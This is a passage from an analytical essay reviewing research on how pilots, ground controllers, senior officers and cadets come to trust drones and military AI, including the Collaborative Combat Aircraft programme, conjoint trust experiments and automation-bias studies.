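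Macdonald and Schneider separate confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Their critics replied with evidence of use. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), written by a group that includes senior Predator and Reaper pilots, reports that over 70% of Reaper strikes in the battle for Sirte, in Libya, were "danger close", meaning that the weapon could injure friendly troops and the ground commander had to give explicit permission. Some strikes landed within 25 metres of friendly troops. Nearly everyone in the survey had wanted a crewed aircraft in this situation.

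These strikes show reliance on drones, but reliance also depends on which aircraft are available, since a unit under attack will take whatever it can get. Anderson and colleagues answer that if availability explained the strikes, drones' share of Air Force strikes in the region should have levelled off or fallen as more fighters arrived. Instead it rose from about 7% in 2015 to 9% in 2016. They attribute the rise to capability, because in a city the drone's small missile could hit an enemy beside friendly troops when a fighter's bomb would have killed both. That seems right for those battles, but it doesn't contradict the survey, which ended in early 2015, before most of them. Controllers' attitudes may well have changed once they saw what the drones could do.

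### Experience and service

If unfamiliarity caused the preference, experience should have weakened it. Macdonald and Schneider found no significant difference between controllers who had directed armed drones in combat and those who had not. On average, drones carried out only 20% of the strikes that respondents had controlled. Respondents above that average were slightly more favourable to drones, but a difference of that size would appear by chance about 31% of the time.

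Experience could still matter more than the survey detected. Special operations controllers had worked with drones the most, but for security reasons the researchers didn't ask who belonged to that group. They also recruited respondents through referrals, which tends to produce clusters of like-minded colleagues. The survey also included joint fires observers, who help find targets but, as Anderson and colleagues point out, aren't qualified to control an air strike.

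Macdonald and Schneider describe the preference as strong across many demographic groups, but their articles don't compare the services. There are reasons to expect the services to differ. Askonas and Howard note that in 2018 the Marine Corps had no armed drones of its own, so its controllers could seldom train with them. According to Anderson and colleagues, about half of the Marines' controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft, and they may have favoured such aircraft for that reason. In a Hoover Institution discussion of a book written with Macdonald, Schneider later argued that a service's identity is the main reason it buys some technologies rather than others, though controllers may not share the preferences of the headquarters that do the buying.

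The controllers were also judging people, since Anderson and colleagues insist that a controller and a Reaper crew are a team of humans who talk by radio, with a machine in between. The survey therefore provides only limited evidence about AI. But if controllers thought less of a human pilot merely for being far away, they would probably start out trusting an AI agent, with nobody in danger, even less.

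### The uncrewed wingman

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is building uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center reported that ground testing began in May 2025 and that a prototype, the YFQ-42A, was in flight testing by late August. The first Air Force pilot to operate one was Major Greg Search, a test pilot who had flown Reapers.

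In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) describes the first flight in which an AI agent controlled one of these aircraft. The agent had to hold a set altitude and speed inside a marked area and decide which way to turn to stay there. This would be easy for a human or an ordinary autopilot, but the agent made an inappropriate turn, and Search ordered it onto a planned heading to reduce the chance of a mid-air collision.

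Search compares the change in his job to becoming a dog handler, a comparison Wood also makes, but his main worry is that operators will trust such agents too little. Pilots learn to treat any surprise from a machine as a malfunction, whereas an agent is useful because it can find a good solution its operator hadn't thought of. Search argues that if pilots override everything unexpected, the Air Force will have paid billions for just another drone.

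Auto-GCAS gained pilots' trust in nearly the opposite way, because its designers chose a manoeuvre that every pilot knew. An agent that did only what pilots expected would be easier to trust but less useful.

Search proposes that the Air Force write an "agent manual" that would apply to any aircraft running the same software. The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a person. An agent trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might switch to a strike mission more easily than to an area with one corner cut off. Simulators would map how reliable the agent is at each task, and operators would compare the training conditions with the day's conditions. The manual would also rate a task as harder when the operator has little attention to spare, as when a fighter pilot can send only one command every five minutes.

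Probabilities on the map would help, but an operator who has just been surprised needs to know how often the agent's surprising actions are wrong. Suppose an agent flies 100 patrol legs and does something unexpected on ten of them. Six of the surprises are clever and four are errors, and it makes no other mistakes. The map would show it as 96% reliable, but once it has surprised its operator, the chance that it is wrong is 40%. Near another aircraft, that risk easily justifies overriding the agent, even though most of the overrides would be unnecessary. The manual would have to report how often surprises turn out well, which is difficult to measure because each surprise may be new.

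The agent's shared software creates another problem. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports research in which fighter pilots worked with several uncrewed aircraft, one of them unreliable. The unreliable aircraft demanded more mental effort, but the researchers found no evidence that it damaged the pilots' trust in similar aircraft. That trust is well calibrated if each aircraft fails for its own reasons. But in the Air Force's programme, all versions share a core of autonomy software, so a pilot who sees one turn the wrong way because of a software bug should immediately become wary of the rest.

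Trust also changes over time. Wang (2025) and six colleagues reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights, from 2021 to 2023, of an aircraft that could fly with or without a pilot. They argue that a fixed list of factors can't describe trust well, because the factors vary during operations and trust varies with them. A pilot's trust rating after the first flight may therefore be a poor predictor of their trust after the fiftieth.

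### Doctrine, training and permissions

Air Force leaders have talked about trust as something the service must produce, though the Patriot crews of 2003 already had high trust. At a panel on AI agents, published as AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey said the aim for the next five years was "high trust human machine teams". Colonel Timothy Helfrich expected crewed and uncrewed aircraft to fly together in large exercises within that time.

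By September 2026, the discussion had shifted to what the Air Force would have to change. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reported that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions before they were comfortable with AI agents.

The LeMay Center's *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting* announced a doctrine note on the promise and risks of AI. According to Search, Air Combat Command has also drafted three volumes of operating manuals for the new aircraft. He has read the drafts and says that no existing guidance teaches an operator to tell whether a surprising agent is smart or broken. He doesn't want senior leaders simply to tell units how to use the agents, because he thinks the people who fight with them should decide what is valuable. He also thinks "expect the unexpected" is too imprecise for a manual.

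Training has the widest support. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, considers simulations and exercises the key to trust between operators and uncrewed aircraft, according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). Kendall is not neutral about these machines. Days earlier, he had compared them with human operators and said "Let the AI do it", as Stassis (2026) reported in *‘Let the AI do it’*. A RAND study urged the Air Force to treat AI as a readiness issue across critical career fields, not just for aircrew. It proposed short certificates that people could add up over time, according to *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026).

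The evidence from the F-16 test pilots supports Kendall's view, since seeing the system work was one of their main reasons for trusting it. The evidence from the ground controllers supports it much less, because those with more drone experience were barely more willing to choose drones. Perhaps practice builds trust quickly only when the people practising see the machine perform well. A simulator also contains only the surprises that its designers thought of or that the agent happens to produce there, and an enemy will look for others.

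Permissions are the most disputed part, because they decide how much a machine may do before anyone can object. Search expects that agents could one day handle everything from engine start to the flight home, except choosing targets and using weapons. Defence against drone swarms puts more pressure on that limit. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) covers a September conference panel at which Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, said airmen must be able to trust a system when they have seconds to respond. Hiatt wants people in the loop at first, but eventually wants them only to start the process and then stay out of it. Epirus, which makes weapons for this kind of defence, would profit from that permission. But the time pressure is real, and a person with three seconds to approve a shot may add very little to the decision.

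### The pilot, the controller and the commander

Hobbs and colleagues, writing about autonomous spacecraft, distinguish between a system's operators, its engineers and the "consumers" who depend on its results. This distinction helps explain why people in air operations ask for different things.

| Person | What they could lose | What they can check | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 pilot with Auto-GCAS | Their life, or a mission that a false alarm ruins | Demonstrations, the display and any activations | No needless interference, a reliable and familiar recovery |
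| Operator of an uncrewed wingman | A nearby crew, through a collision, or the mission | The agent's behaviour, if there is attention to spare | A way to tell a good surprise from a fault |
| Ground controller | Their life and their unit's | A voice on the radio and where the weapons land | Skill and a crew committed to the troops below |
| Commander who authorises the system | Other people's lives, the mission and their own position | Test results and records from many flights | A known level of risk and clear responsibility |

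The pilot's standard is the easiest to turn into a specification, because the developers of Auto-GCAS could measure what annoyed pilots and design the system to avoid it. The operator of an AI wingman wants the same things but can't have a complete list of what the agent may do. This is presumably why the Air Force pilots Lopez and colleagues interviewed wanted to understand how a machine had reached its decision.

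A commander can accept risks that neither the pilot nor the ground controller would choose. The US military's standard risk table, which Hobbs and colleagues reproduce, combines the probability of an accident with its severity. It gives a remote chance of a catastrophe the same grade, "serious", as a marginal loss that happens frequently. This is a reasonable way to compare hazards across a fleet, but the two risks are not the same to a pilot flying close to the agent or a controller lying 25 metres from the target.

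The standards could conflict in a single flight. Suppose an uncrewed jet is protecting a ground controller's unit when an enemy fighter attacks the pilot directing the jet. The jet breaks away to draw the fighter off, and the pilot survives. The pilot would probably trust the jet more. The commander might agree that it made the right choice, because it saved a pilot and perhaps an expensive aircraft. But the controller, still under fire, might trust it less because it left.

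## How senior officers and cadets decide whether to trust military AI

The US armed forces choose their generals and admirals from among war college students, so these students will have a large say in which AI systems reach the troops. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated how much they would trust a range of hypothetical systems.

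### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment makes officers weigh several features together. If researchers asked about one at a time, officers would probably say that they want accuracy, human control, few civilian casualties and a successful mission. Each person sees a series of descriptions, called profiles, in which a computer picks the level of every feature at random. Each of Lushenko's officers rated nine profiles, with nine features per profile. The right-hand column below shows an invented profile.

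| Feature | Possible levels | Sample profile |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Ground, air, space | Air |
| Purpose | Strikes or non-lethal work such as intelligence collection | Strikes |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial, maximum | Maximum |
| Control | Manual, shared between human and machine, fully autonomous | Fully autonomous |
| Civilian casualties | From 0–2 upwards | 20–22 |
| Friendly soldiers saved | From 0–2 upwards | 200–220 |
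| Contribution to the mission | Low, medium, high | High |
| Regulation | None, US, international | None |
| Other countries using it | China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel, Saudi Arabia | China |

After reading a profile, the officer rated it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). A rating of 2 for this profile would be hard to interpret, because the officer might dislike the autonomy, the casualties or the lack of regulation. But across hundreds of random profiles, the most precise and moderately precise systems have roughly the same mix of other features. If the most precise systems get higher ratings on average, precision is very likely the reason.

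Random selection also produces odd combinations, such as a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. Lushenko defends this by arguing that real military planning also involves uncertainty and missing information. That defense seems a little generous, since an officer who finds a profile absurd may stop taking its numbers seriously.

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a neutral 3 becomes .50 and a 4 becomes .75. A marginal mean is the average trust in all profiles that share one level of a feature. The marginal mean was .70 for maximum precision and .59 for moderate precision. An average marginal component effect is the change in average trust when one feature switches from a baseline level to another. For precision it was .11, or a bit less than half a point on the original five-point scale. Lushenko describes such effects as changes in the probability of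 trust, but the officers gave ratings, so it is safer to read them as changes in the average rating.

Both figures can hide how the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, officers might give moderately precise systems .50 for strikes and .68 for intelligence work, and give the most precise systems .70 for both. If strikes and intelligence work were equally common, the marginal means would be .59 and .70, as in the study, but nearly all the benefit of precision would come from strikes. To find such patterns, researchers have to examine features in pairs, which takes more data.

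### What the officers trusted

The sample was small. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko reported nearly 100 high-quality responses, which produced more than 800 ratings, and described the officers as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. But they answered consistently. When Lushenko showed them the same profile before and after the nine tasks, their two answers agreed 87% of the time.

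| Feature | Level | Average trust | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Maximum | .70 | +.11 against moderate |
| | Substantial | .62 | |
| | Moderate | .59 | Baseline |
| Control | Shared | .68 | Baseline |
| | Fully autonomous | .59 | −.09 against shared |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection | .68 | +.07 against strikes |
| | Protection | .66 | +.05 against strikes |
| Civilian casualties | Highest level | .47 | −.31 against 0–2 |
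| Soldiers saved | Lowest level | .58 | Baseline |
| Contribution to the mission | High | .67 | +.05 against medium |
| Regulation | International | .67 | +.09 against none |
| | US | .66 | |

Lushenko predicted that all nine features would matter, and seven did. The other two, whether the system was on the ground, in the air or in space and which other countries used it, made no clear difference. However, a few officers wrote that Chinese use worried them because China might also have developed ways to defeat the technology.

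Officers trusted systems with shared control the most. They trusted both fully autonomous and manually operated systems less, so they seem to want the machine to do some of the work. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", one wrote, but conceded that it is a big part of the future. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust by .12. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable. That is stricter than the 90% that many soldiers at the Army's weapons events asked for in telling friend from foe.

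Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect on trust. Trust averaged .47 at the highest casualty level, and the effect of −.31 implies an average of about .78 for systems with almost no civilian casualties. The effect of contributing to the mission was only .05, but the two effects don't show how much more these officers care about civilians than about the mission, because the size of each effect depends on the range of levels in the survey. Casualties ranged from almost none to a very large number (one officer mentioned 1,000 to 2,000), while the contribution to the mission ranged only from medium to high. A system that ruined the mission might have lost much more trust.

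It is also a little surprising that the average, .47, is so close to neutral, given how many people these systems would harm. But it includes systems that saved large numbers of soldiers, and some officers evidently accepted civilian casualties in return. One would distrust any system that caused 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save two soldiers at most, but was "willing to accept civilian casualties if it saves at least as many US soldiers". Trust shifted at around 200 to 220 people for both civilians and soldiers, and depended somewhat more on the civilians. Once civilian deaths exceeded 20 to 22, officers trusted the system less however much it helped the mission.

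A conjoint experiment can only measure the effects of features its designer includes. The infantry soldiers who had just used armed drones and robots worried about batteries, weather and weight, but Lushenko's profiles included none of these. Senior officers might not have cared about them anyway, since they would not be carrying the equipment themselves.

### Civilian lives and international rules

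Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology in the belief that it will reliably perform as expected. Lushenko contrasts this with "perceptions of legitimacy or rightful conduct", which may matter for trust in politics or the courts. By this definition, trust in military AI depends only on performance, yet the officers gave higher ratings to systems that spared civilians and followed international rules.

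The definition would work if restraint counted as a kind of performance, but expected performance would then include the rightful conduct that Lushenko meant to leave out. The officers may not have had this definition in mind. Their scale ran from strong distrust to strong trust, and they could apply their own notion of trust.

International regulation added .09 to trust, almost as much as raising precision from moderate to maximum. Someone who cared only about performance would have little reason to care about regulation, because each profile already stated how precise the system was, how many soldiers it saved and how much it helped the mission. In surveys of the American public that Lushenko cites, regulation had made no difference to support for AI.

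Officers might have assumed that a regulated system had passed stricter tests, in which case they were still judging it on performance. Lushenko also suggests that officers may trust a regulated system more out of self-interest, because broad oversight may protect them by spreading the blame when civilians die. One respondent did raise lawful conduct, trusting US regulation but wanting international oversight "to ensure compliance to international laws". The ratings can't show how many officers thought this way.

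Lushenko emphasizes international regulation, but the officers trusted AI about equally under international and American regulation. The averages were .67 and .66, a difference well within the range of chance. Both were higher than the average for unregulated systems, which was about .58, calculated by subtraction. Officers who thought that Congress should approve the military's use of AI also tended to trust it more, by .14, though the evidence for this is weaker. Lushenko randomly assigned the features but not this opinion, so something else about these officers may explain their trust.

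Researchers can measure the two kinds of trust separately. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, asked a representative sample of Americans about both trust in a system's reliability and interpersonal trust, the kind that people place in one another. If Lushenko's officers had answered both questions, it would be clearer whether international rules made a system seem more dependable, more deserving of a place in the unit, or both.

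### From the battlefield to the war room

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about "strategic-level decision-making", meaning leaders' debates over whether to use force abroad. But the officers read a scenario about a large war against an equally strong enemy, in which US Army forces adopt a new AI technology. The scenario included nothing about advising a president or a general on whether to escalate. Two years earlier, in a Modern War Institute article, Lushenko had described the same survey as a study of trust in AI partners "on the battlefield".

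The features also fit a weapon better than an advisory system. A strike system is precise if it seldom misidentifies a target. The meaning of precision is much less clear for a system that advises on whether an enemy is bluffing, especially if the war it warned of never happens.

Lushenko answers that these attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, because senior officers have to connect battlefield operations with strategy. He invites sceptics to repeat the survey with an openly strategic scenario. That is a reasonable research proposal, but his own work gives some reason to doubt that the attitudes carry over.

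*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment, run in the same month at the same colleges, that did vary the level of war. Officers read about AI used for either tactical or strategic decisions, with either human or machine oversight, and a baseline group read a version that specified neither. They then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it.

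Trust in strategic AI was 18.8% lower than in the baseline group under machine oversight, the lowest result of the four, and 10.5% lower under human oversight. Both differences were statistically significant, but in a second analysis only the one for machine oversight was. Officers seem more willing to trust a strategic system when people supervise it, which agrees with the conjoint result on autonomy. But Lushenko compared each group with the baseline and reports no test of one against the other, so the gap between them might be partly chance.

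That comparison also concerns who supervises the AI, with the level of war held constant. The ratings of support are the best sign that the level of war matters. Officers most supported tactical AI under machine oversight, in which software directs people in combat, and least supported strategic AI under machine oversight. Lushenko quotes the scholar Kenneth Payne's prediction that such machines will make "incredible combatants, but limited strategists".

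Oddly, the officers supported the tactical version significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko thinks they may feel obliged to embrace it because the Army and Navy are building their plans for future wars around it. A simpler possibility is that they fear facing an enemy who has it. Officers who believed that the United States must adopt AI if other countries adopt it also reported more trust in AI. But in the conjoint experiment, naming another country that used the system had no effect. Perhaps worry about an arms race is too settled for one line in a profile to change it much.

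None of these officers was using an AI system when they answered. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame at the Army War College in which players did use one. A team planning for US forces in the Pacific asked the system for a plan, but the plan ignored limits on resources. Half an hour into play, the team realised the plan was flawed, yet one member still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

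In a crisis exercise earlier that month, officers training as Army strategists instead settled on a far less aggressive policy than the machine had first recommended. Wilcox and Metcalf admit that their evidence is anecdotal. The system in the Pacific game also ran on GPT-4o, which is far less capable than 2026 models, and a better model would make fewer such mistakes. That could make deference more common, since a staff that sees few errors has less reason to check. Still, unlike the conjoint scenario, these games involve planning and policy, and they show that an officer may follow a machine's plan even after seeing its flaws.

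### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey experiment to the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. Nearly 500 cadets completed it, giving more than 4,000 ratings. According to the Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted AI partners more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly if those systems contributed the most to the mission.

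This suggests that the cadets put more weight on results and would forgive a machine for errors that their future commanders would not. Some of those errors would kill civilians. The younger cadets in Tossell's experiment seemed more protective of civilians, at least after a second message reminded them. But that experiment showed them the number of civilian deaths, whereas "moderate precision" is an abstract phrase that doesn't mention victims.

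In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes about Future War* (2024), Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow also studied cadets' views on the types of warfare that AI could bring. These include what Sparrow calls minotaur warfare, in which humans fight under the direction of a machine. The name reverses the more familiar centaur, which has a human head in charge of an animal's body. Lushenko discusses the results with Sparrow and Henschke in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast, and says that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions. Lushenko writes in a 2026 article that neither the cadet study nor the one on senior officers found a wish to hand decisions over to machines entirely.

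The cadets seem to have initially trusted strategic AI more than AI that would command them in battle. This is understandable, because they will soon be lieutenants and would be the ones taking its orders. The senior officers most supported tactical AI under machine oversight, though few of them would have to follow its orders in battle. However, the officers' support exceeded their trust, so one group's support should not be compared with the other's trust as if they were the same measurement.

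The evidence on rank and level of war is thus of very uneven quality.

| Comparison | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control and full autonomy, among senior officers | More trust in shared control | Tested directly in the conjoint experiment |
| Trust and support for tactical AI under machine oversight, among senior officers | More support than trust | Tested directly in the second experiment |
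| Human and machine oversight of strategic AI, among senior officers | A smaller loss of trust with human oversight | Each group tested against the baseline only |
| Battlefield and war-room AI, in the conjoint experiment | The same attitudes apply to both | Assumed, because every officer read the same scenario |
| Cadets and senior officers | More trust among cadets | Inferred from separate surveys a month apart |
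| Different ranks of senior officer | Differences "to a limited degree" | Stated in Lushenko's introduction, with no comparison in the findings |

If the gap between cadets and senior officers is real, it may come from differences in age, education or combat experience rather than rank. In Lushenko's second experiment, officers with more education trusted AI less, so education could explain part of the gap. Lushenko also cites research in which people born between 1997 and 2007, the generation of most of these cadets, were sceptical of AI. That counts against the common explanation that people who grew up with computers trust them more.

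In the podcast, Sparrow warns against deferring to the young on this question. People who have lived with a technology may stop fearing it because they have learned that the fears were silly, or because they have got used to what they lost and no longer notice. A survey can't show which is true, and Henschke adds that either generation's trust may be misplaced. Researchers would learn more by watching what people do with a machine's advice, as others have done with West Point cadets identifying aircraft.

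Sparrow also warns senior commanders not to assume that younger people will feel and behave as they do. A colonel might approve a targeting system with a mediocre error rate on the condition that a human checks every target, expecting that person to be as wary as the colonel. If the cadet survey is accurate, the lieutenant who checks the targets may let more mistakes through, especially on the most important missions.

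## West Point cadets and a machine's advice on identifying aircraft

The university cadets in Lushenko's survey seemed ready to forgive a machine that misidentified targets, but they had only read about it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, advice on identifying aircraft and recorded whether they took it. The cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and education, but rejected its correct advice about as often as the civilians did. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education made the cadets more careful, but their evidence for this explanation is much weaker than their evidence that the cadets were careful.

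### Ten aircraft and ten chances to switch

Each cadet had to decide whether the aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The cadets began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right.

In each of ten timed rounds, the cadets then had 10 seconds, or sometimes 7, to call a partly hidden aircraft friendly or enemy. The last five rounds were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely.

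After a cadet's first answer, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, usually offered an opinion. Cadets read that this team member either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was "still undergoing testing". They then saw their first answer again and gave a final one. But in about one round in nine, they got no advice and read that the team couldn't reach them, and their first answer stood.

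A computer chose at random which adviser appeared, how the screen described it and whether its advice was right. So the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing. If all the versions were equally likely, as the published totals suggest, both were right only about half the time. The cadets would have had difficulty noticing this, because the adviser could change from one round to the next.

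The cadets took the survey in May 2025, in a median of 12 minutes. They came from an international relations course that every cadet has to take. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, and just under half completed the survey.

### The nine-country study

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had already given the same task to about 9,000 adults in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice.

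They switched most often when advised by an extensively tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, though, they switched more often for the algorithm than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to outperform a partly trained person. How an algorithm's testing was described mattered little to people with below-average trust in AI, but substantially to those with above-average trust.

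Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The study's main result is that the estimated chance of switching answers after an algorithm's advice rose from 20% for people with the least background to 25% for those in the middle, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject become overconfident.

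The curve counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it measures reliance, not automation bias. Some better evidence that knowledge helped comes from people who had done badly in practice. As their AI background increased, the share of their switches that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Kahn and colleagues compared the West Point cadets with the 702 people in Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

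### What the error rates count

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in the comparison | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed the algorithm's wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected the algorithm's correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled rate of following wrong advice, using only easier rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% understates the chance that a cadet will follow a wrong recommendation, because the 516 rounds include some in which the algorithm was right. If it was wrong in half of them, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 258 rounds, or 7.8%. The same calculation gives 18.0% for the public. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives nearly the same figures, 8.3% and 18.2%. It uses 870 of the easier rounds from the two groups combined, all with wrong advice, and adjusts for several differences between the groups. The larger percentages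 therefore describe the same gap as the smaller ones, but are based only on rounds with wrong advice.

The gap is probably real, although it is based on only 20 mistakes by cadets. A simple test puts the odds of it arising by chance below 1 in 1,000, but that test treats every round as independent, even though each person played several. The model accounts for this, and its figures imply odds closer to 1 in 100.

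Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice doesn't make them any better at taking correct advice. But the numbers for correct advice are harder to accept. If the algorithm was right in half of the rounds, the cadets rejected about 89% of its correct recommendations and the public about 90%.

A person can reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer. The cadets got 77% of their practice answers right. At that rate, their first answers would have been wrong in only about 119 of the 516 rounds, so they couldn't have rejected the algorithm's correct advice 229 times. Either their first answers got much worse once they were timed, to 56% right at best, or the 229 includes rounds in which correct advice confirmed a correct answer and there was nothing to reject.

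Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from the cadets' confidence in their own first answers. The cadets also changed their answers about as often on an algorithm's advice as on a human's, so whatever made them keep their answers seems to have had little to do with algorithms.

### A sentence about testing

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an algorithm (6.5%) or a human (6.1%) made no clear difference. Among the matched members of the public, both the level of testing and the type of adviser made little difference. They changed their answers in 11.7% of rounds for a well-tested adviser and 11.4% for one still in testing, and in 12.1% for an algorithm and 11.1% for a human.

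The paper gives two different sets of overall switching rates. The rates are 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in its discussion of switching, but 14% and 23% in its tables of basic statistics. Cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public in both sets. But since one set is about double the other, it is unclear how much either group relied on advice in absolute terms.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of calibrated trust. Relying more on well-tested systems is a good habit, because real testing usually reveals something about a system. In this experiment, however, the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often, and the cadets nearly doubled their reliance because of that one-sentence description. In service, the description would come from an army's assurance process or a manufacturer's brochure, and an officer's trust would be well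 calibrated only if the people who wrote it had judged the system accurately.

Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a general scale of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59), yet they followed advice less. One question was a better guide to this difference. When asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, more cadets disagreed than agreed, by about 7 percentage points, while in the public sample more people agreed than disagreed, by about 27 points.

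### Did training make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the result as evidence about training and described the cadets' errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot". The experiment included no chatbot and no training. Kahn and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the results suggest training helped but can't prove it.

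Their explanation is plausible. West Point teaches every cadet some AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". Cadets also expect to use such systems in combat, which gives them a reason to learn where the systems fail. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) had already argued that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias.

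A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the matched public got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell one tail from another should probably accept a well-tested machine's identification, and it would be unfair to call that a bias.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and AI background, and still found that the cadets followed wrong advice less often. The nine-country study also suggests that skill matters only modestly, since each extra correct practice answer was associated with about one percentage point less switching after an algorithm's advice. The cadets averaged one and a quarter more correct answers than the public, which would explain perhaps a point and a half of the nine-point gap in the paper's tables. But five untimed practice rounds are a crude measure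 of how well someone identifies aircraft in seven seconds, and they may not measure effort at all. The cadets may have looked more carefully because they will soon have to make such decisions.

The same model casts some doubt on the training explanation. If education about AI protected the cadets, people who knew more about AI should have made fewer mistakes, but AI background made no significant difference. However, the model would not detect a curve like the one in the nine-country study, and Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets are further along that curve, past the point where a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The cadets averaged 0.41 on the background scale, compared with 0.25 for the matched public.

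But the position of the peak depends on how the curve is drawn. In the raw averages, reliance is highest at a score of around 0.22, which puts the cadets well past the peak. The coefficients of the fitted curve put the peak at about 0.42, almost exactly the average cadet's score. Kahn and colleagues also changed the weighting of the scale's parts between the two studies, so neither comparison is exact.

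The three years between the surveys are a bigger problem. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on the year, that the average person's understanding of AI probably hadn't changed much, and that the cadets' training is the most important difference between the groups. The first reply is right about the pictures, but the experiment is about how people respond to advice, and their expectations of a machine's advice may well have changed. By 2025 a student was far more likely to have caught a chatbot making something up. Kahn and colleagues also say that some of the cadets' higher AI scores are "undoubtedly" due to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. The third reply assumes that training matters most, which is what the study was meant to find out.

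Selection would still be a problem even if both surveys had been run in the same month. The academy chooses its students, and they choose a military career, so they may have been harder to sway before their first class. The public sample also came from nine countries, and the model does not control for country. Researchers could run a better test by giving the task to new cadets, cadets about to graduate and civilian students in the same month. Better still, they could teach half of a class about automation bias before the task and the other half afterwards.

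Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Experiments in other armed forces also found little sign of automation bias, so West Point's courses are less likely to be the whole explanation. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment with 81 Australian officer cadets. The cadets watched videos through a simulated remote weapon and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some videos had labels imitating those of an object-recognition AI. The cadets decided about equally well whether the labels were correct, incorrect or absent. The researchers had told them that the labels could be wrong, which may be why they ignored them.

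Researchers in Israel tested 2,015 military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, and less aversion when features explained the system's recommendations. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence. In the study, aversion meant approving strikes less readily when a machine recommended them than when an intelligence officer did. The West Point cadets showed no aversion by that definition, since they treated algorithms and humans alike.

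### What the cadets never faced

Every round showed the cadets an aircraft and asked them about it, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would overlook a problem that the machine had failed to flag. An air-defence operator may make that mistake after hours of watching a quiet screen. Even the rounds without advice couldn't show whether the machine's silence made the cadets less careful, because the cadets had no chance to reconsider in those rounds.

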